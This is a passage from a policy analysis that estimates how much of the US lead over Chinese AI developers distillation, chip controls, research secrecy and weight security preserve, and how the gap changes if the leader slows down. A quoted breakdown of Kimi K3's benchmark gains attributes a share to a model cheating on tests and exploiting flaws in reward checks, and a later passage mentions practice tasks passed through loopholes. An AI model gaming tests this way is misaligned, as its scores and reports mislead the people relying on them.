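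The White House declared foreign distillation a national security threat in a memorandum the day after the committee vote. The strongest step under discussion is to put distillers on the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not listed any company over distillation, though Zhipu was already on the list. It also cites David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, as suggesting that AI developers' own defenses against distillation could make government action less urgent.

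Other proposals concern who may use Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would ban the federal government from using them or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would impose much the same ban on the Defense Department. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, describe versions of the defense bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. Such bans would reduce Chinese developers' sales but wouldn't stop them from collecting frontier models' answers for distillation.

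A bipartisan bill from late October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In their November report, the two House committees also recommended sharing more threat information and penalizing illicit extraction. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

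### The possible gain in months

No one has published a measurement of how many months of lead any of these defenses preserves, but the formula for a single gain can give a range. If distillation without any defenses is worth 4.9 months, the earlier figure for a threefold gain, then a defense preserves between zero and 4.9 months, depending on how much of that gain it prevents.

| Gain in effective compute that distillers still get | Months it is worth | Months the defense preserves |
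|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 2-fold | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| None | 0 | 4.9 |

Contract terms, ownership bans and identity checks have probably preserved less lead than the first row shows, since Alibaba ran the largest known distillation campaign after Anthropic had introduced all three. Hiding models' reasoning and detecting distillation quickly might together preserve one to three months if every leading US company matched the better end of Anthropic's results. If only one company did so, the gain could be close to zero. The only measure that could approach the last row is for all the leading companies to hold models back for several months.

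All these figures would be smaller if distillation matters as little as Lambert believes. They also apply only once the answers that followers have already collected are out of date, so a defense that began in autumn 2026 would not have its full effect until well into 2027.

The middle option looks affordable by comparison. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and given up meaningful revenue. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens is worth $10 million. That is little to pay for a month of lead, but the company that gives up the revenue shares the benefit with every competitor, including any that keeps selling to the distillers.

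## What followers can do with their own chips and researchers

Even if every leak stopped, followers would keep improving by using their own chips and staff and the research that others publish. The faster they can do that, the less a leader gains from security. A follower that could progress at 90% of the leader's speed without leaks would fall only 1.2 months further behind each year, however good the leader's security was.

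### The compute gap

National totals are a fairer guide to what the best-equipped follower could do than the best-known comparison, which sets a rich leader against two of the smaller Chinese developers. In that comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven, somewhat lower than Parrack's nine.

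The gap in chip production is much wider. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of product roadmaps projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in the figure, since it competes with Chinese developers and the paper argues for tighter export controls. But Epoch AI's estimates are similar, at under 4% in 2026 and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. As Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei makes weaker chips and fewer of them, and the two shortfalls multiply.

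Both the US and China have chip suppliers besides Nvidia and Huawei. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Huawei accounts for a little over three quarters of the computing power from domestic chips in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts China's chips from every source.

Anthropic also cites a study that projects an elevenfold US advantage over China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. If that figure is comparable with today's ratio of seven, the increase would add about two months of lag, again assuming that the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

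Domestic chips have a large share of the Chinese AI-chip market, but the total supply is small. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) covers sales in the first half of the year, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts domestic chips at more than half of the market. As Li's title indicates, the most demanding training still runs on Nvidia hardware, though Chinese chips can also be used for it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

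Companies with few chips can stay within months of the frontier by concentrating them on training their best models, since even US companies use only a fraction of their chips to train theirs. In the 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with one factory can build a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but it can't make as many or try out as many new designs.

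The chip shortage limits what Chinese developers can offer customers. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Zhipu had limited sales of its programming subscription to 20% of their earlier level, and that DeepSeek had suffered an outage of nearly 12 hours amid a severe lack of computing power. This counts against Lambert's suggestion that Chinese developers have more chips free for training because they serve fewer people, since a lack of spare chips may be why they serve fewer people.

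### Rented and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk measures China's chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 16% |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached almost the same number by estimating what it would take to train and serve China's models, but acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

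On these figures, just over half of the computing power available to Chinese companies is smuggled or rented. AI companies cannot prevent this by guarding their own secrets.

Much of the Chinese compute counted as domestic may have been made in Taiwan. Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a front company, enough for the equivalent of roughly 1 million H100s. That is more than the 700,000 or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts from Huawei in total.

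Successful smuggling usually goes unreported, so it is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s that were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI scales this up by assuming that investigators find about a quarter of such shipments, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers by the volume each one handles. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of the computing power inside China, and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

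Trade records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese developers could lawfully rent Nvidia chips abroad until this autumn. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Parekh, relaying a report by The Information, writes that most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centers outside China, and that those chips were vital to training Kimi K3. ChinaTalk now looks mistaken to have doubted, because of communication delays, that Chinese developers could use distant data centers for large training runs.

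The Commerce Department moved to restrict this route on November 16, 2026. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the new rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Parekh adds that data centers in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil need a license to host advanced chips for Chinese customers, and that existing sites have 90 days to get one.

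A crackdown on smuggling stops new deliveries but leaves China with the chips it already has, whereas the owner of a rented chip can cut off access overnight. As an illustration, losing every rented chip would set China as a whole back by about two months, while losing four fifths of its computing power would set a single company back by about seven. Moonshot seems closer to the second case. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

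### What the followers have invented

Some of the followers' progress is clearly their own. When a standard language model writes a new word, it uses stored data on every earlier word, and in a long text this data fills up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed entry per word instead. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that this cuts the memory per word by a factor of almost 43 in DeepSeek's V3 design. DeepSeek also developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network that older methods used to predict the scores.

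Moonshot went further with the memory problem. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Linear attention only doubles it, because the model keeps a table of fixed size instead of a record that grows with the text. But old and new information then mix in the table. A published design called DeltaNet reduced this mixing by looking up what the table already held and writing only the correction. Its successor, Gated DeltaNet, added a controlled rate of forgetting. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, sets that rate separately for each channel of the table.

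Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines these layers with DeepSeek's latent attention, and Zhipu uses a later DeepSeek design. The Chinese developers therefore learn a good deal from one another, which US companies could not prevent by keeping their own secrets. This makes the group faster than any one of them would be alone.

Single inventions yield modest gains when measured in time. Another of K3's new components gives each layer of the network direct access to the outputs of earlier layers, which makes training 1.25 times as efficient. The leader usually makes that much progress in one month.

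Leaders can use these ideas too. DeepSeek has published its efficiency techniques, and Western researchers have adopted some of them, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (2026). How many of them the best US models use is unknown, because the leading companies no longer describe their designs. Epoch AI points out that these companies still follow the academic literature, presumably for good reason. Inventions that both sides use don't change the gap. Chinese developers would therefore keep more of the benefit of their inventions if they published less, as Anthropic thinks they have begun to do.

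### Researchers and where they work

Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that DeepSeek's founder attributes China's lag to a lack of computing power, not talent. Although Liang would like more chips and Anthropic wants China to have fewer, Anthropic also describes the Chinese developers' talent as world-class.

US companies can outbid Chinese ones for individual researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI finds that US pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and suspects that this gap is one reason most Chinese researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

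Researchers who return to China can matter a great deal. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta before returning to Beijing, according to an opinion piece from the think tank CEPA. Tilmanr and Schaeffer list returning researchers among the ways China benefits from the United States, but most of what Yang brought back must have been general skill that no confidentiality agreement covers. Liang, by contrast, studied in China and reportedly made a point of hiring researchers trained there.

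China's pool of AI researchers is probably growing. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89% drop in the migration of AI talent to the United States. When fewer researchers move there, fewer could later take a US company's methods back to China, but more skilled researchers stay in China.

### Can a steady ratio explain a steady lag?

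The measured lag has stayed within a fairly narrow band for years. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that this is because the ratio between US and Chinese developers' total compute has hardly changed. Many people instead take the steady lag as a sign that followers depend on the leaders' work.

The reasoning is that a company's rate of progress depends on how fast its compute grows, not how much it has. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, but both companies' supplies grow fivefold a year and both use the same methods. The follower then reaches each level of effective compute a fixed time after the leader. That delay is the time the leader takes to multiply its effective compute by ten, which is 10.2 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

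This is longer than the four to eight months that most evaluators measured in 2026, so on these assumptions something must be helping the followers. A six-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of only 3.9-fold, so followers have made up a factor of about 2.6. Distillation could account for all of it, since its estimated gain is several-fold, and so could a follower's choice to put a larger share of its chips into one flagship model. But if the leader's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as it would with tenfold progress in methods, a tenfold shortage of chips produces a lag of only 7.1 months, which is already within the measured range.

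The ratio may not be steady. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, but it lacks good data on total budgets. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. They can afford to because their combined AI revenue is about ten times that of China's six leading AI companies together. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

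Spending forecasts, by contrast, suggest that the gap is narrowing slightly. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites an estimate that large US technology companies outspent their Chinese counterparts on capital projects by 7.5 to 1 in 2025 and will outspend them by 6.7 to 1 in 2026. But a dollar buys less computing power in China, where smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price.

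A more basic objection is that followers with a tenth of the chips can run far fewer experiments. Epoch AI notes that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies rich in compute. If followers had to find everything themselves, their methods would improve more slowly, and the lag would grow even if the ratio of chips stayed constant. The steady-ratio argument therefore works only if ideas reach the followers, and it doesn't show whether that happens through published papers, parallel discovery or theft.

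### A range for the follower's own pace

Chips and methods can be combined into a rough estimate. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold. Let *c* be the yearly growth of the follower's compute, and *x* the share of the leader's progress in methods that the follower would achieve from its own research and from published work, measured in logarithms. The follower's own pace is then:

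r = (ln(c) + x · ln(3)) / ln(15)

| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | *x* = one third | *x* = two thirds | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (steady ratio) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The bottom row uses Epoch AI's figure for how fast the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing. For a year or two, a follower that loses its rented chips and depends on Huawei might not match even that rate.

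Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from K2 to Kimi K3, over about a year, is one clue to *x*. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is 83% of a threefold improvement. Part of it came from improved data, and if that data included Claude's answers, the figure for unaided work must be lower. One third seems a reasonable lower limit for *x*, since followers can build on a large published literature and on one another's open models.

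A reasonable estimate of the best Chinese developers' own pace is therefore 0.5 to 0.9, with a midpoint of about 0.7. A US follower such as Google has roughly as many chips as the leader, so its own pace would be close to 1.

Much of the range's width comes from uncertainty about chips. The lower half becomes more likely if the new rental rule works, and the upper half if Chinese companies can rent from other providers. Moonshot warned that the time between its releases could double, which would halve its rate of progress if each release is as large a step as before. But Moonshot is unusually dependent on foreign data centers and has reason to emphasize the rule's harm.

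Uncertainty about how fast the leaders' methods improve contributes as much. If those methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain is 40% of the leaders' progress on a log scale, and the follower's own pace at a steady ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.65. AI that speeds up research could lower that pace further, because the company with more chips can run more of this AI.

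A follower can fall further behind even without secrecy. In the bottom row of the table, a follower with access to all of the leader's methods still advances at only 0.74 of the leader's speed, so the lead grows by about three months a year. Secrecy accounts only for the differences along a row. With threefold progress in methods, it preserves 3.2 months a year if *x* is one third and less than one month a year if *x* is 83%. Cutting off distillation would add a one-time gain of three to five months.

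## Published estimates and which closure buys the most time

If the best Chinese developers can progress at about 0.7 times the leader's speed on their own, closing every leak would add roughly 3.6 months to the lead each year. Others have made claims about how long the lead would be without leaks, but most gave no calculation, and they considered different leaks.

### The published claims

The largest estimate in months comes from Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. In its May 2026 policy paper, the company wrote that the US and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, but only if they stop Chinese developers from smuggling chips, using chips in data centers abroad, and distilling US models. Otherwise, Chinese models might stay only a few months behind.

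The paper gives no calculation for the range and doesn't divide it between chips and distillation. It is also unclear whether the company means a forward-looking or a backward-looking gap, though the paper's example is forward-looking, with China matching the leading models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. If a follower progresses at three quarters of the leader's speed, a forward-looking gap of 12 to 24 months equals a backward-looking gap of 9 to 18 months, which is the range to compare with today's measured lead of four to eight months.

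The claim is plausible if export enforcement works. As an illustration, the table starts from a six-month lead and adds the gains estimated in earlier sections:

| Component | Months |
|---|---|
| Lead in mid-2026 | 6 |
| Loss of distilled outputs | 4 |
| Loss of all rented chips | 2 |
| Two years in which the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold | 6 |
| Lead in mid-2028 | 18 |

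The calculation assumes that the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and that its methods still reach the follower. Eight of the 12 added months come from restricting the follower's chips. Cutting off distillation alone would bring the lead to only ten months. The total is probably a little too high because, as Anthropic notes, a follower with fewer chips also gets less out of distillation.

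The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a stronger claim about distillation alone. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, writes that without distillation the US lead "might be far larger than seven months", but he doesn't say how much larger. He recommends that US intelligence agencies estimate how much capability China gains from each type of theft, and he would need such an estimate to support his claim.

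With a threefold gain from distillation, the lead would be about 12 months instead of seven, a substantial difference but less than "far larger" suggests.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, published the most detailed breakdown. Thezvi quotes it in full. Leech was guessing at the sources of what thezvi calls Kimi K3's "outsized benchmark gains", not of its whole capability:

| Source of the gains | Share |
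|---|---|
| Tuning to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning to common uses, with shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and exploiting flaws in how they reward answers | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that leading Western models didn't already have | 10% |
| Underlying improvement that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

The 15% for distillation applies only to the outsized part of K3's score. The rest of the score would still have been high, and some of it may also depend on earlier distillation, so the 15% could understate how much K3 relies on US models. The share can't be converted into months, because Leech doesn't say what score would have been normal.

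Of the 15%, Leech assigns only three points to imitating Claude's answers. The other 12 come from using leading models as judges, either to grade training data Moonshot generated itself or to decide which of its model's answers to keep. If that is roughly right, hiding Claude's reasoning would block only a small part of what Moonshot gained, since a judge's verdict can be very short.

In an August essay in *America First*, mtslive uses Leech's split as a rough guide to how far Chinese progress depends on US models, while admitting that this is speculation. mtslive also proposes measuring what proportion of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of US models. That wouldn't show how much later the release would have appeared without those capabilities.

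Other experts doubt that distillation is the main explanation, though they give no numbers. Toner told the Senate in April that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were "at least as important". If "several" means at least three, distillation accounts for at most a quarter of the combined effect of distillation and those factors. US security measures can't affect some of the other factors, such as Chinese researchers' own talent.

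Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a House committee a similar view on the day Mahmood's brief came out. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that distillation does "not fully explain" Chinese progress, and also credited more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing power abroad.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming distillation for K3, but some people there have been cautious about doing so. Dean Ball, who works there, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away the model's performance, according to thezvi. When asked whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

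The next table sets these claims beside two from earlier sections.

| Who | Claim | What stops | Applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, a US developer | 12 to 24 months | Smuggled and rented chips, distillation | 2028 | Scenario without a calculation |
| Mahmood, at a policy think tank | "Far larger than seven months" | Distillation | Spring 2026 | The steadiness of the lag |
| Aschenbrenner, formerly at OpenAI | Years | Leaks of research secrets | The years after 2024 | Secrets as valuable as 10 to 100 times more compute |
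| Ahmed | Up to nine months | Some chip access and distillation | Near future | Projection |
| Leech, an independent researcher | 15% of K3's outsized gains | Distillation from Claude | July 2026 | Personal guess |
| Toner and Chan, at research institutes | No figure | Distillation | Spring 2026 | Expert judgment |

Most of these estimates can't confirm or refute one another because they assume different restrictions. Ahmed's nine months and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months both concern chips and distillation, but Ahmed describes tighter limits on sources that stay partly open, while Anthropic assumes firm action on both and allows until 2028 for the effects to build up. Aschenbrenner assumes that secrets are protected and the API stays open, while Mahmood assumes the reverse.

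Parrack values the US research lead at only a few months, but seems to mean the current lead, after years of leaks. Aschenbrenner means the lead that companies could have had by preventing those leaks, so the two estimates may not contradict each other.

### Does a steady lag show copying?

The best Chinese models have trailed the best US ones by a few months since early 2025. Chinese developers may be repeatedly distilling new US models and then releasing their own a few months later. Mahmood thinks this explains the lag better than independent innovation does. The main rival explanation is that Chinese developers have had a roughly constant fraction of the leaders' chips, which would also keep the lag steady.

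The lag has been less steady than the argument requires. Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 to 2025 range from 4 to 14 months. The lag has looked steadier since early 2025, but that period was little more than a year long when Mahmood wrote.

The two explanations imply different lags when AI progress speeds up. If the lag is the time needed to collect answers, train a model and release it, the lag should stay about the same in months. If the lag comes from a shortage of chips, it should shrink, as it did from 10.2 months to 7.1 in the earlier example of a tenfold shortage.

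Some of the evidence fits the chip explanation better. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell by about a third from 2025 to 2026. Thezvi observes that the shorter lag covers roughly the same amount of progress, since AI was advancing faster. Cloutier and colleagues likewise found that open models stayed two to three releases behind while the lag in months fell. But followers may also have become quicker at copying, which would produce the same result.

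Comparisons between companies count against the chip explanation. K3's preliminary ECI score put it ahead of models from Google, Meta and SpaceX, according to thezvi, although each of those companies has far more chips than Moonshot. Distillation could be part of the reason K3 scored higher, but so could better research decisions or a greater willingness to put most of the available chips into one model.

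Scaling01 suggests a more direct test. US developers build their models to refuse dangerous requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work, so a model heavily distilled from them should be unusually weak in these fields.

The results so far are mixed. In AISI's simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, although it was close to Opus 4.8 on many of the programming benchmarks its developer reported. A security researcher quoted by thezvi found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of their own tests. But K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on a computational biology test. Fable 5 refused most requests on that test, so Moonshot is unlikely to have learned that skill from Fable. Weakness in hacking can also have an innocent cause, since a developer may leave hacking out of the training data.

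A steady lag is poor evidence for any particular source of help, because almost any source can produce one, including distillation, gossip and published papers. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so help tends to increase with the gap. Suppose a follower alone makes 0.7 months of progress for each month the leader makes, and outside help closes 5% of the gap each month. At a lag of six months, the help adds 0.3 months of progress per month. The follower then matches the leader's pace, and the lag stays at six months.

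If distillation provides half of that help and the leader cuts it off, the lag eventually settles at 12 months but grows by only 1.6 months in the first year. If distillation provides a quarter of the help, the lag settles at eight months. Mahmood's claim therefore holds only if distillation provides about half of all outside help, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's view that several other factors matter at least as much.

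### A ranking of the channels

The ranking below includes chips from abroad. They aren't a leak of the leader's work, but they compete with security measures for political attention. The table compares closing each source at the start of 2027 with leaving it open, and gives the difference in the lead two years later. It is an illustration based on these assumptions:

- The lead starts at six months, and the follower keeps pace with the leader while everything stays open.
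- The leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with threefold growth from methods.
- All the leading US companies take the same measures.
- A theft of weights has a 20% chance of happening each year and cuts the lead to one month. Better security reduces the chance to 5%.
- Secrecy stops half of the leaks of methods that followers couldn't find or read about themselves.
- Export enforcement removes half of the rented chips and slows the follower's compute growth from fivefold to 3.5-fold a year.

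| Source | Average gain in months | Months at stake in the worst case | How far closure is feasible | How soon it pays | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from abroad | 4 | 8 | Partly, by governments | Months for rented chips, years for new supply | Small for AI developers, large for chip sellers |
| Distillation | 1 to 3 | 5 | Largely, if all leading companies act | When collected answers go out of date | Lost revenue and wrongly blocked customers |
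| Research methods | 1 to 3 | 6 | Poorly for visible ideas, better for training details | After three to seven months, then more each year | Slower research |
| Weights | 1.3 | 5, all at once | Well against criminals, doubtfully against a state's best operation | On the day a theft would have succeeded | Modest up to SL3, heavy at SL5 |

For chips, distillation and methods, the worst case assumes that the follower keeps full access that the leader could have cut off completely, and that the high estimate of that access's value is right. For weights, the worst case is a theft that better security would have prevented. The rows can't be added together because the sources overlap.

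Restricting access to chips preserves the most lead on average. Limiting distillation and keeping methods secret preserve about equal amounts, but limiting distillation should rank second because companies can do it sooner and without slowing their own research. Securing weights preserves the least on average, but it matters most to anyone who needs the lead to exist on a particular day, because only the theft of weights could erase five months of lead overnight.

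### The case for each coming first

**Chips.** Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra argued for this order before a Senate committee, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). A shortage of chips also reduces the value of every leak. Anthropic's 2026 paper adds that an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in methods, because finding better methods takes many experiments.

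The main objection to export controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (a wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips). If they did so within a year, domestic production would grow fivefold, as fast as the leaders' training compute. Production would grow only 2.2-fold a year if the increase took two years, about as slowly as in the tightest case considered earlier. Shortages of memory chips make the faster schedule doubtful.

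The practical argument for starting with distillation is that followers are distilling US models now, on a scale that companies can measure. A developer can change its API in weeks, without new buildings or security clearances.

The gain is limited, however, because it comes only once, while slower growth in chips or methods lengthens the lead every year. Toner also warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could be counterproductive if it draws effort away from other threats. A security team chasing fraudulent accounts, for example, has less time to guard the weights. If Lambert is right that distillation contributed little to K3, distillation would rank last in the average column.

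Keeping research methods secret could preserve the most lead over a long period. If, without leaks, followers could make only a third of the leader's progress in methods, perfect secrecy would preserve 3.2 months of lead each year, or about 13 months after four years. Stopping distillation would still preserve at most five months by then.

But perfect secrecy is unrealistic, and it would preserve only about three months over the same four years if followers could achieve 83% of that progress by themselves. The case also depends on fast progress in methods. If that progress were tenfold a year instead of threefold, perfect secrecy would preserve 4.7 months a year in the favorable case.

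**Weights.** Toner notes that experts broadly consider frontier weights the highest priority for AI companies to protect. Strong protection also preserves the lead gained from other defenses. If those defenses lengthened the lead to 18 months, a thief who needed one month to get the newest model running would erase 17 months of it. In that case, reducing the yearly risk of theft from 20% to 5% would preserve an average of 4.5 months over two years, more than the realistic gain from closing any other source in the table.

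The order in which to work on the closures therefore differs from their ranking by average gain. High-level security takes years to build, so a leader that starts securing its weights only once its lead is long will be poorly protected when it has the most to lose.

### Which assumptions change the order

Over six months, only a successful theft or the loss of rented chips could make much difference, because followers would still be using the answers and methods they had already collected. Over four years, new chip supply and research methods matter most.

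The probability of theft is unknown, and it matters just as much. With a six-month lead, weight security would have to lower the two-year chance of theft by 40 percentage points to match a two-month gain from stopping distillation, but the assumed reduction is only 26 points. With a 12-month lead, a reduction of 18 points would be enough.

Cooperation between companies could also change the ranking. Defenses against distillation need all the leading companies to take part, but protecting one company's methods has some value even if the others are careless, provided they haven't found the same methods.

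Heavy use of AI in AI research, which may already be under way, would probably change the order most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI is more cautious. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, an interview with Lambert (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's programming agent had been doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they find the agent valuable, but not as strong evidence that progress will soon sustain its own acceleration.

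If AI doubled the leader's rate of progress in methods, from threefold to ninefold a year, the leader's effective compute would grow 45-fold a year. A threefold gain from distillation would then be worth 3.5 months instead of 4.9. An isolated follower that had been progressing at 0.7 times the leader's speed would progress at only half the leader's new speed, and the lead would eventually grow by six months a year.

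Protecting the weights would then buy the most time even on average, if the follower had enough chips to use them. Stealing the model that does the research would let the follower catch up within weeks and also speed up its own research. Because the follower's chips limit how many copies it can run, chip controls would be the best protection after a theft.

Distillation would matter less if leaders kept their best research models to themselves. But followers could still use the public models as research assistants, and Anthropic lists this among the reasons China might approach parity by 2028. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent this, because an engineer who asks Claude to fix a training program needs only the corrected code. US companies would have to keep such engineers from using their models at all, so identity checks and ownership bans matter more than they would if distillation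 were the only concern.

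## What happens to the lead if the leader slows down

The estimates so far assume that the leader keeps working at full speed. But many people want a longer lead so that the leader can slow down without falling behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

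A six-month lead would last exactly six months into a pause only if the follower kept advancing at the leader's normal speed. A follower that relied entirely on the leader's work would run out of things to copy and stop too, while one that relied entirely on its own chips and researchers would carry on as before.

### Would followers slow down too?

In their December 2026 essay, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the most important question is what the gap between US and Chinese models would look like if the United States slowed down, rather than how many months Chinese models are behind. They consider a case where no deal with China is possible and US companies slow down anyway. A US slowdown would mainly affect the part of Chinese capability that they trace to the United States. They would focus particularly on distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

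In the August essay, mtslive speculates that if Chinese progress depends on US progress, slowing US models alone might be enough to slow everyone, without a treaty. The idea comes from a tension between two claims that the same people sometimes make: that the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, and that Chinese models improve by copying US ones. mtslive grants that Chinese developers have talented teams and techniques of their own.

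*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, based on reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. A rival's worked answers help a model get its first successes. A developer can also get those by having its own model try each task many times, training it on the correct attempts and repeating, though this takes more computing power. The harder problems are building varied practice tasks that a model can't pass by exploiting loopholes, and dealing with unreliable checking software. A developer has to solve those with its own engineers, so losing access to US models would do little harm to this part of its work.

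The tension that mtslive noticed disappears if followers depend only partly on US work. If the leader stopped, the best Chinese developers would slow to their own pace, estimated earlier at 0.5 to 0.9 times the leader's normal speed, but they would still catch up.

### The gap at half speed

If the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed and all leaks are closed, so that the follower advances at its own pace *r*, the gap changes by *s* − *r* each calendar month. The gap is measured in months of the leader's progress at full speed.

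If a leader with a six-unit lead slows to half speed and the follower's own pace, *r*, is 0.6, the gap shrinks by 0.1 units a month and closes in five years. If *r* is 0.3, the gap grows by 0.2 units a month. An *r* of 0.3 is below the estimated range, so a US leader's lead would more likely shrink.

The usual measurements would not show this at first. With *r* at 0.6, the follower spends the first ten months of the slowdown reaching capabilities that the leader passed at full speed. The published lead, which is the backward-looking gap, therefore grows from six calendar months to ten, so the slowdown appears to lengthen the lead even though the real distance falls from six units to five.

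If the leaks stay open, the follower also has a backlog of models it can still query and methods it has learned about but not yet applied. If it kept going at the leader's normal speed, it would catch up with a half-speed leader after a year. More realistically, the help from leaks would shrink in proportion to the gap, as in the earlier example of a steady lag. In the table, this help is just large enough to hold the gap at six units when the leader works at full speed.

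| Follower's own pace | Leaks | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Closed | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | Open | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Closed | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.3 | Open | 2.8 | 2.0 |

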